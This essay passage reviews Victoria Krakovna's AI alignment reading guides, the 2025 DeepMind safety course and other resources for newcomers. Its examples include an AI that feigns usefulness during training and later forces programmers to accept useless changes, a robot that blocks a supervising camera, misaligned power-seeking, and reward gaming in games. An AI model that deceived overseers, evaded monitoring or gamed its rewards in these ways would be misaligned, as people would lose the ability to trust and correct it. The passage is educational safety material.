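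This is a good objection to Krakovna's definition of outer alignment, which requires a reward function that perfectly represents the designer's wishes. It is a weaker objection to her distinction between two kinds of failure. The boat still learned a bad policy from rewards for the wrong behaviour, and the CoinRun agent still learned the wrong goal even though its rewards were correct. Turner's approach also requires developers to predict what a given course of training will produce, which nobody can yet do reliably.

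People also cannot always tell which gap a failure belongs to. Suppose developers train an AI to write changes to a program, and human programmers reward it by accepting the useful ones. The programmers never make a mistake during training. Once in use, the AI forces people to spend their days accepting useless changes. In a quiz of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, a majority called this outer misalignment. A second version described the same failure but added that the AI had been planning the takeover during training and wrote useful changes only to win trust. Almost all of the researchers called this version inner misalignment.

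The confusion arises because the design specification is unclear outside training. If it is "write changes that programmers judge useful", the AI departed from it, but if it is "write changes that programmers accept", the AI fulfilled it. CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is defined in code, so everyone agrees on what the reward would have been for reaching the moved coin.

Richard Ngo responds to this criticism in *Outer vs inner misalignment* by asking what caused the behaviour. If the system isn't trained after release, the rewards somebody would have given it afterwards cannot have affected it. Failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards count as outer misalignment, and those caused mainly by the way the system generalized count as inner misalignment. Both versions of the programming case are therefore inner misalignment, because the programmers' feedback was right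 throughout. This is the best reply to the criticism, since it keeps the useful distinction and drops the hypothetical rewards. Failures with both causes are still hard to classify. If the programmers had occasionally accepted a useless change, nobody could say exactly how much those mistakes contributed.

The division also takes the designer's wishes as given, so a system that carried out a malicious designer's plan would be aligned in Krakovna's sense. The 2026 position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* distinguishes three concepts of alignment in machine learning research and argues that a measure that promotes one can be counterproductive by the standards of another.

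Krakovna's own vocabulary has changed. The abstract of her Tufts University talk gives outer and inner alignment as examples of components. The abstract of her University of Maryland talk keeps the split between components and enablers but gives "reward design and generalization" as examples of components. The Maryland talk is probably later, since its abstract calls her employer Google DeepMind, a name that dates from 2023. The new terms describe two jobs for researchers and do not require anyone to assign every failure to one side.

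### The February 2025 course

On 14 February 2025, Krakovna and her Google DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah announced *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*. The course is for students, researchers and professionals. Its short recorded talks and exercises last about 75 minutes and come with slides and a workbook. After a four-minute introduction, it covers the alignment problem (28 minutes), DeepMind's technical approach (27 minutes) and governance (18 minutes).

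The first part opens with the evidence that AI is heading for superhuman capabilities, then turns to the risk from systems that plan. In *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna describe a simple planner that considers every possible plan, predicts its consequences, scores them by some metric and carries out the highest-scoring plan. In their toy example, which involves no machine learning, people want a robot to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives a point for every box. A security camera watches the robot as a precaution. If the camera would lead someone to stop the robot after the first box, a plan that begins by blocking the camera scores higher because it lets the robot push in more boxes, even if the robot has no dislike of supervision.

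Blocking the camera is an instrumental subgoal, something useful for reaching another goal. Students design their own example, choosing from subgoals such as staying in operation, gaining resources and tricking people into thinking the system is helping them.

A ten-minute talk, the longest in the course, covers where misaligned goals come from. In the exercise that follows, students use two questions to tell failures apart.

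| | Was the training data incorrect? | Does the system act competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

The first question is close to Ngo's test, and it does not require working out what the reward would have been in situations that never arose in training. The second separates a wrong goal from a simple breakdown, both of which the 2022 overview had placed in the same gap.

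Students then classify four real cases. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent learned to lure an enemy off a cliff repeatedly because each round earned enough points for an extra life. This is specification gaming, as is the quiz's flipped Lego block. GPT-3's failure to repeat certain strange pieces of text looks like capability misgeneralization, since the model was not competently pursuing anything. The hardest case is InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, which gave detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house. The right answer here seems to be "It depends", which the workbook allows. If the model's trainers had rewarded similar answers, this was specification gaming. Otherwise, the model may have learned to be helpful without learning the limits they intended.

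Krakovna had already been teaching this pair of causes. In a later forum comment, she wrote that her overview talks used the formula "SG + GMG → MAPS", meaning that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization lead to misaligned power-seeking. She remained unsure how likely deceptive alignment was in large language models, compared with other ways AI could cause harm. The 2022 overview listed power-seeking as one of several bad incentives, well after the methods. The 2025 course covers the danger first, so newcomers learn why misaligned goals matter before they learn about the remedies.

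The technical part begins with an outline of DeepMind's approach and then turns to amplified oversight, the company's name for much of what Krakovna had called scalable oversight. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad. Its guiding principle is "knowing what the AI system knows", which is close to the aim of eliciting latent knowledge. The remaining talks cover robust training and monitoring, interpretability, safer design patterns and alignment stress tests. The 2022 overview had no separate headings for monitoring or stress tests, which can help developers discover that training has failed to produce an aligned system.

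The course's governance part, which has no counterpart in the overview, covers how institutions can support AI safety, the safety practices of frontier companies, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The course has no separate talk on foundations. In 2022 Krakovna surveyed research from several organizations and noted where she had doubts, while the course mainly explains one company's approach. The course is the better choice for someone with an hour who wants to know why AGI might be dangerous and what a leading developer plans to do about it. The overview is still the better introduction to the variety of alignment research, although its examples date from 2022.

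## How newcomers found and used these guides

Newcomers could find Krakovna's guides on her blog and the Future of Life Institute's website, and through forums, talks and directories. It is much harder to tell how many of them read the guides, or whether the guides helped.

### Routes to the guides

The Institute's copy of Krakovna's original reading list was still online in autumn 2026. Unlike the version on her blog, it does not direct readers to the resources page, so someone who found it would have no warning that a newer version existed. Only a line at the bottom names her blog as the source.

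Krakovna also cross-posted some of her writing to LessWrong, including the 2022 overview. Two of her 2023 posts there, one on DeepMind's alignment strategy and one on how to talk about AI risk, have 128 and 116 points. Points come from members' votes, so they are a poor guide to how many newcomers read a post.

People could also hear the overview as a talk at Tufts University or the University of Maryland, or in the recording that Krakovna put online. Neither university's announcement gives an attendance figure.

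At least one reader shared Krakovna's work outside AI safety circles. Schaefer (2018), a research engineer at MIT, recommended her blog in *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He linked to her collection of specification gaming examples and to her post about the discussion with Leike, which had appeared eight days earlier. He did not mention the resources page.

Two directories list that page. In December 2024, Linsefors's directory *lots of links* had it under "Some other reading", apart from the courses and study guides. She meant the directory for looking up specific things, and suggested that newcomers who felt overwhelmed contact AI Safety Quest, which offers guidance. By 2026 the page was also one of 24 entries in AISafety.com's *Self-study* list, under "Technical Alignment". DeepMind's short course is under "Introductory" in the same list, so a beginner browsing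 by category would probably reach the course first.

The careers organization 80,000 Hours directed readers to these directories but did not recommend Krakovna's page itself. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) is a guide for students planning their degrees, written with contributions from Krakovna and others. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a note to it recommending newer resources, including a collection by AI Safety Support, the group behind Linsefors's directory. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (80,000 Hours, 2025) lists 67 resources, chosen in consultation with the organization's advisers. The list includes AISafety.com but not Krakovna's page.

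### Who read them?

The clearest first-hand account of using the resources page comes from *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, an April 2020 guide whose author had already been reading about alignment for years. It says that Krakovna's references "significantly helped expand this list". Some newcomers may therefore have found her selections through this guide, which credited her only under "Special mentions".

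There is better evidence that newcomers encountered one of her articles, *Specification gaming*. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum by Richard Ngo. One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. For the next round, starting in January 2022, Ngo put the article first among the core readings on goals and misalignment and allowed 15 minutes for it. Some participants no doubt skipped it, but people are more likely to read an assigned article that their group will discuss that week than one link among hundreds.

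Neither Krakovna nor the Institute appears to have published page views for the reading list or the resources page, and no newcomer seems to have described learning from them. There is therefore no basis for judging how much she influenced newcomers.

### A survey of alignment resources

In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI risk podcast AXRP, asked people how useful they had found 24 alignment resources. He had others promote the survey so that respondents would be less likely to flatter his podcast. Of the 139 people who gave information about themselves, 68 said they were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 said they were already paid for such work. Only 99 people's ratings were usable, partly because a fault in the survey corrupted the answers of anyone who went back and changed a rating.

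Respondents selected the resources they had spent more than half an hour on and rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). They also rated how likely they were to recommend each one to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher, from 0 (a chance below 20 percent) to 4 (a chance above 80 percent).

Filan reported each resource's average rating and its total, which is the average multiplied by the number of raters. The rankings by average and by total were quite different. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also on Krakovna's list, averaged 2.6 and totalled 166, which implies about 64 raters. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, had the highest average, 3.4, but too few participants to come near the top by total.

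Among people trying to enter the field, AI Safety Camp and a machine learning bootcamp each averaged 3.5, AGI Safety Fundamentals 3.2, and conversations with researchers 3.1. Paid researchers were most likely to recommend AGI Safety Fundamentals to newcomers, scoring it 3.7, followed by Rob Miles's explanatory videos at 3.4. Newcomers gave those two the same scores. They gave the bootcamp 4.0, though only two people rated it.

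Filan did not ask about Krakovna's resources page, her 2022 overview or any other personal reading list, so his results are not evidence for or against them. The averages come from people who had chosen to spend time on a resource, and those who complete a demanding programme may be keener than those who skim a web page. The survey is good evidence that AGI Safety Fundamentals was popular with both newcomers and professionals, but it does not establish that a course teaches the same person more than a reading list would.

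### Four ways to guide a newcomer

AGI Safety Fundamentals, AISafety.com and the shallow review each do something that a personal reading list cannot. The shallow review is an annual survey of technical AI safety research, and Arb Research published its third edition in December 2025.

| | Selection | Explanation | Feedback | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's reading list | One researcher's judgment | A short note on most works | Readers can suggest additions | When she revises it |
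| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | A designer's weekly sequence | Key ideas, notes and exercises | Weekly discussion with a facilitator | Revised between rounds |
| AISafety.com | Broad, by a volunteer team | A sentence or two per entry | Readers can send corrections | Scheduled checks |
| The 2025 shallow review | About 800 links, from more than 3,000 collected | Aims, people and criticisms for each research agenda | Specialists review their own areas | A new edition each year |

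For a beginner, the biggest difference between the course and Krakovna's notes is probably whether anyone notices when they misunderstand something. The organizers put participants into groups of four to six with similar backgrounds, and each group met its facilitator for an hour and a half a week. The notes can help a reader choose a paper, but they can't correct a misreading of it.

Facilitators' attention costs money, whereas a list can serve another reader for free. For the 2022 round, EA Cambridge offered each facilitator $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, so 25 facilitators would have cost $25,000.

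A course can also follow up with its participants. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, an index of posts, includes a June 2024 report on the 2022 alignment course with the headline "5→37% working on AI safety". Participants were already interested in the field, so some would have found such work anyway, and the headline figure doesn't measure how many. Nobody has a comparable figure for Krakovna's page.

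The shallow review covers far more research than Krakovna did, but less expertly. It was written by people who were, by their own admission, "not specialists in almost any of it" and who spent only about two hours on each entry. To make up for this, they had ten people read the draft and asked 50 technical researchers to check their own areas. Krakovna is among those thanked for comments. Where they could, they also linked each agenda to its critics. Her reading list includes little criticism apart from the corrections to Tim Urban's essay. But she wrote about problems she had worked on herself, and she kept the list to around forty items, which a reader could plausibly finish.

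AISafety.com is further from the research, because most of its entries link to other people's guides. Its founders built it after hearing that people had trouble finding the right resources, and their announcement, *AISafety.com*, calls it a "list-of-lists". It suits people who do not yet know whether they want a reading list, a course or a local group, but those who have settled on a reading list still have to judge which one is good.

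### Keeping a list up to date

Lists of AI safety resources go out of date quickly. *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* (Akash, October 2022) was last updated in February 2023. Its edits mark one recommended programme as closed and refer readers interested in another to a different internship. In September 2021, del Castillo, Leong and Woods released a spreadsheet of courses and reading lists and asked readers what needed updating. One reader replied with their own list, last updated in April 2020.

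Robertson (2025), in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, wrote that the AISafety.com team would start updating the site on a schedule, having previously made most changes as it learned of them. The team planned to look for new events twice a week, check every two weeks whether funders were accepting applications, and review all the courses every three months. He described this as a minimum, on top of immediate corrections. When the site launched, it relied on volunteers and on money from its owner, Søren Elverlin, so the schedule depends on people continuing to volunteer.

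This works well for application deadlines and dead links, but not as well for reading lists. A volunteer can check in a minute that a link to Krakovna's page works, but only somebody who knows the research can judge whether her choice of papers on corrigibility is still a good one. AISafety.com could at least show when each list was last revised. Its *Media channels* directory does something similar for her blog, but the self-study entry for her resources page has no date.

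Arb Research avoids the problem by covering a fixed period, in this case the year to 30 November 2025, so readers know what an old edition covers. Agendas known to be inactive are moved to a "graveyard" instead of being deleted. But the work grows every year, with about 200 links in the 2023 edition, about 300 in 2024 and 800 in this one. Part of the latest increase came from searching harder, but Arb also estimates that the field is growing by around 20 percent a year, and expects that the review will eventually be too much to do by hand. Arb already used language models to filter and sort links, but the models missed so much that people had to go through the links again.

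AI Safety Quest chose a small set of stable introductory resources because a short list is easier to maintain, particularly if it is limited to older works that remain useful. Much of Krakovna's original list would qualify for such a list. The argument in "The basic AI drives" does not depend on which systems are current, and the boat race is still a clear example of a faulty reward. Her technical entries are more dated because they predate the large language models that most alignment researchers now study.

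### Do shared reading lists make people think alike?

Akash called AGI Safety Fundamentals the most common starting point and worried that a popular curriculum "might get you thinking in the same ways as everyone else". This would matter more in AI safety than in a settled subject. If Krakovna was right in 2017 that research teams should work under different assumptions, having everyone learn the same ones is a drawback for the field.

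One former participant noticed that Ngo had made optional a reading on whether people will build goal-directed AI. That week's required readings all assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. He had assumed the same before taking the course, because AI systems are trained on an objective, but one of the course readings made him doubt it. Ngo agreed that the question was important and swapped in a report by Joe Carlsmith that discusses it. A curriculum can therefore spread or expose a hidden assumption, and one correction reaches everyone in the next round.

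Akash still thought the course was a decent place to start, and suggested finishing it in one to four weeks instead of eight. The other remedies were to spend a week or two on research before having much contact with others, to write down naive ideas for solving alignment, and to try explaining a problem without words such as "reward" or "inner alignment". These exercises would work equally well with Krakovna's list.

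Newcomers may also think alike before they read anything. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, titled a September 2022 post "Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas". If he is right, a shared curriculum could increase variety by getting people past those ideas sooner. Nobody seems to have compared the research ideas of people who took the course with those of people who didn't, so the worry is plausible but untested.

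Reading several lists may not help if they all leave out the same subjects. A commenter on Akash's guide complained that advice for newcomers concentrated on AI and neglected human values, which psychologists and other social scientists have studied for decades. Another replied that researchers were still trying to prevent deceptive alignment and were nowhere near needing a detailed account of human values. That may be a fair way to set research priorities, but it is a weaker reason to leave psychology off a reading list, since people who never come across it are unlikely to find out whether it would help. Krakovna's original list also has no introduction to what psychologists know about human values, even under value learning.
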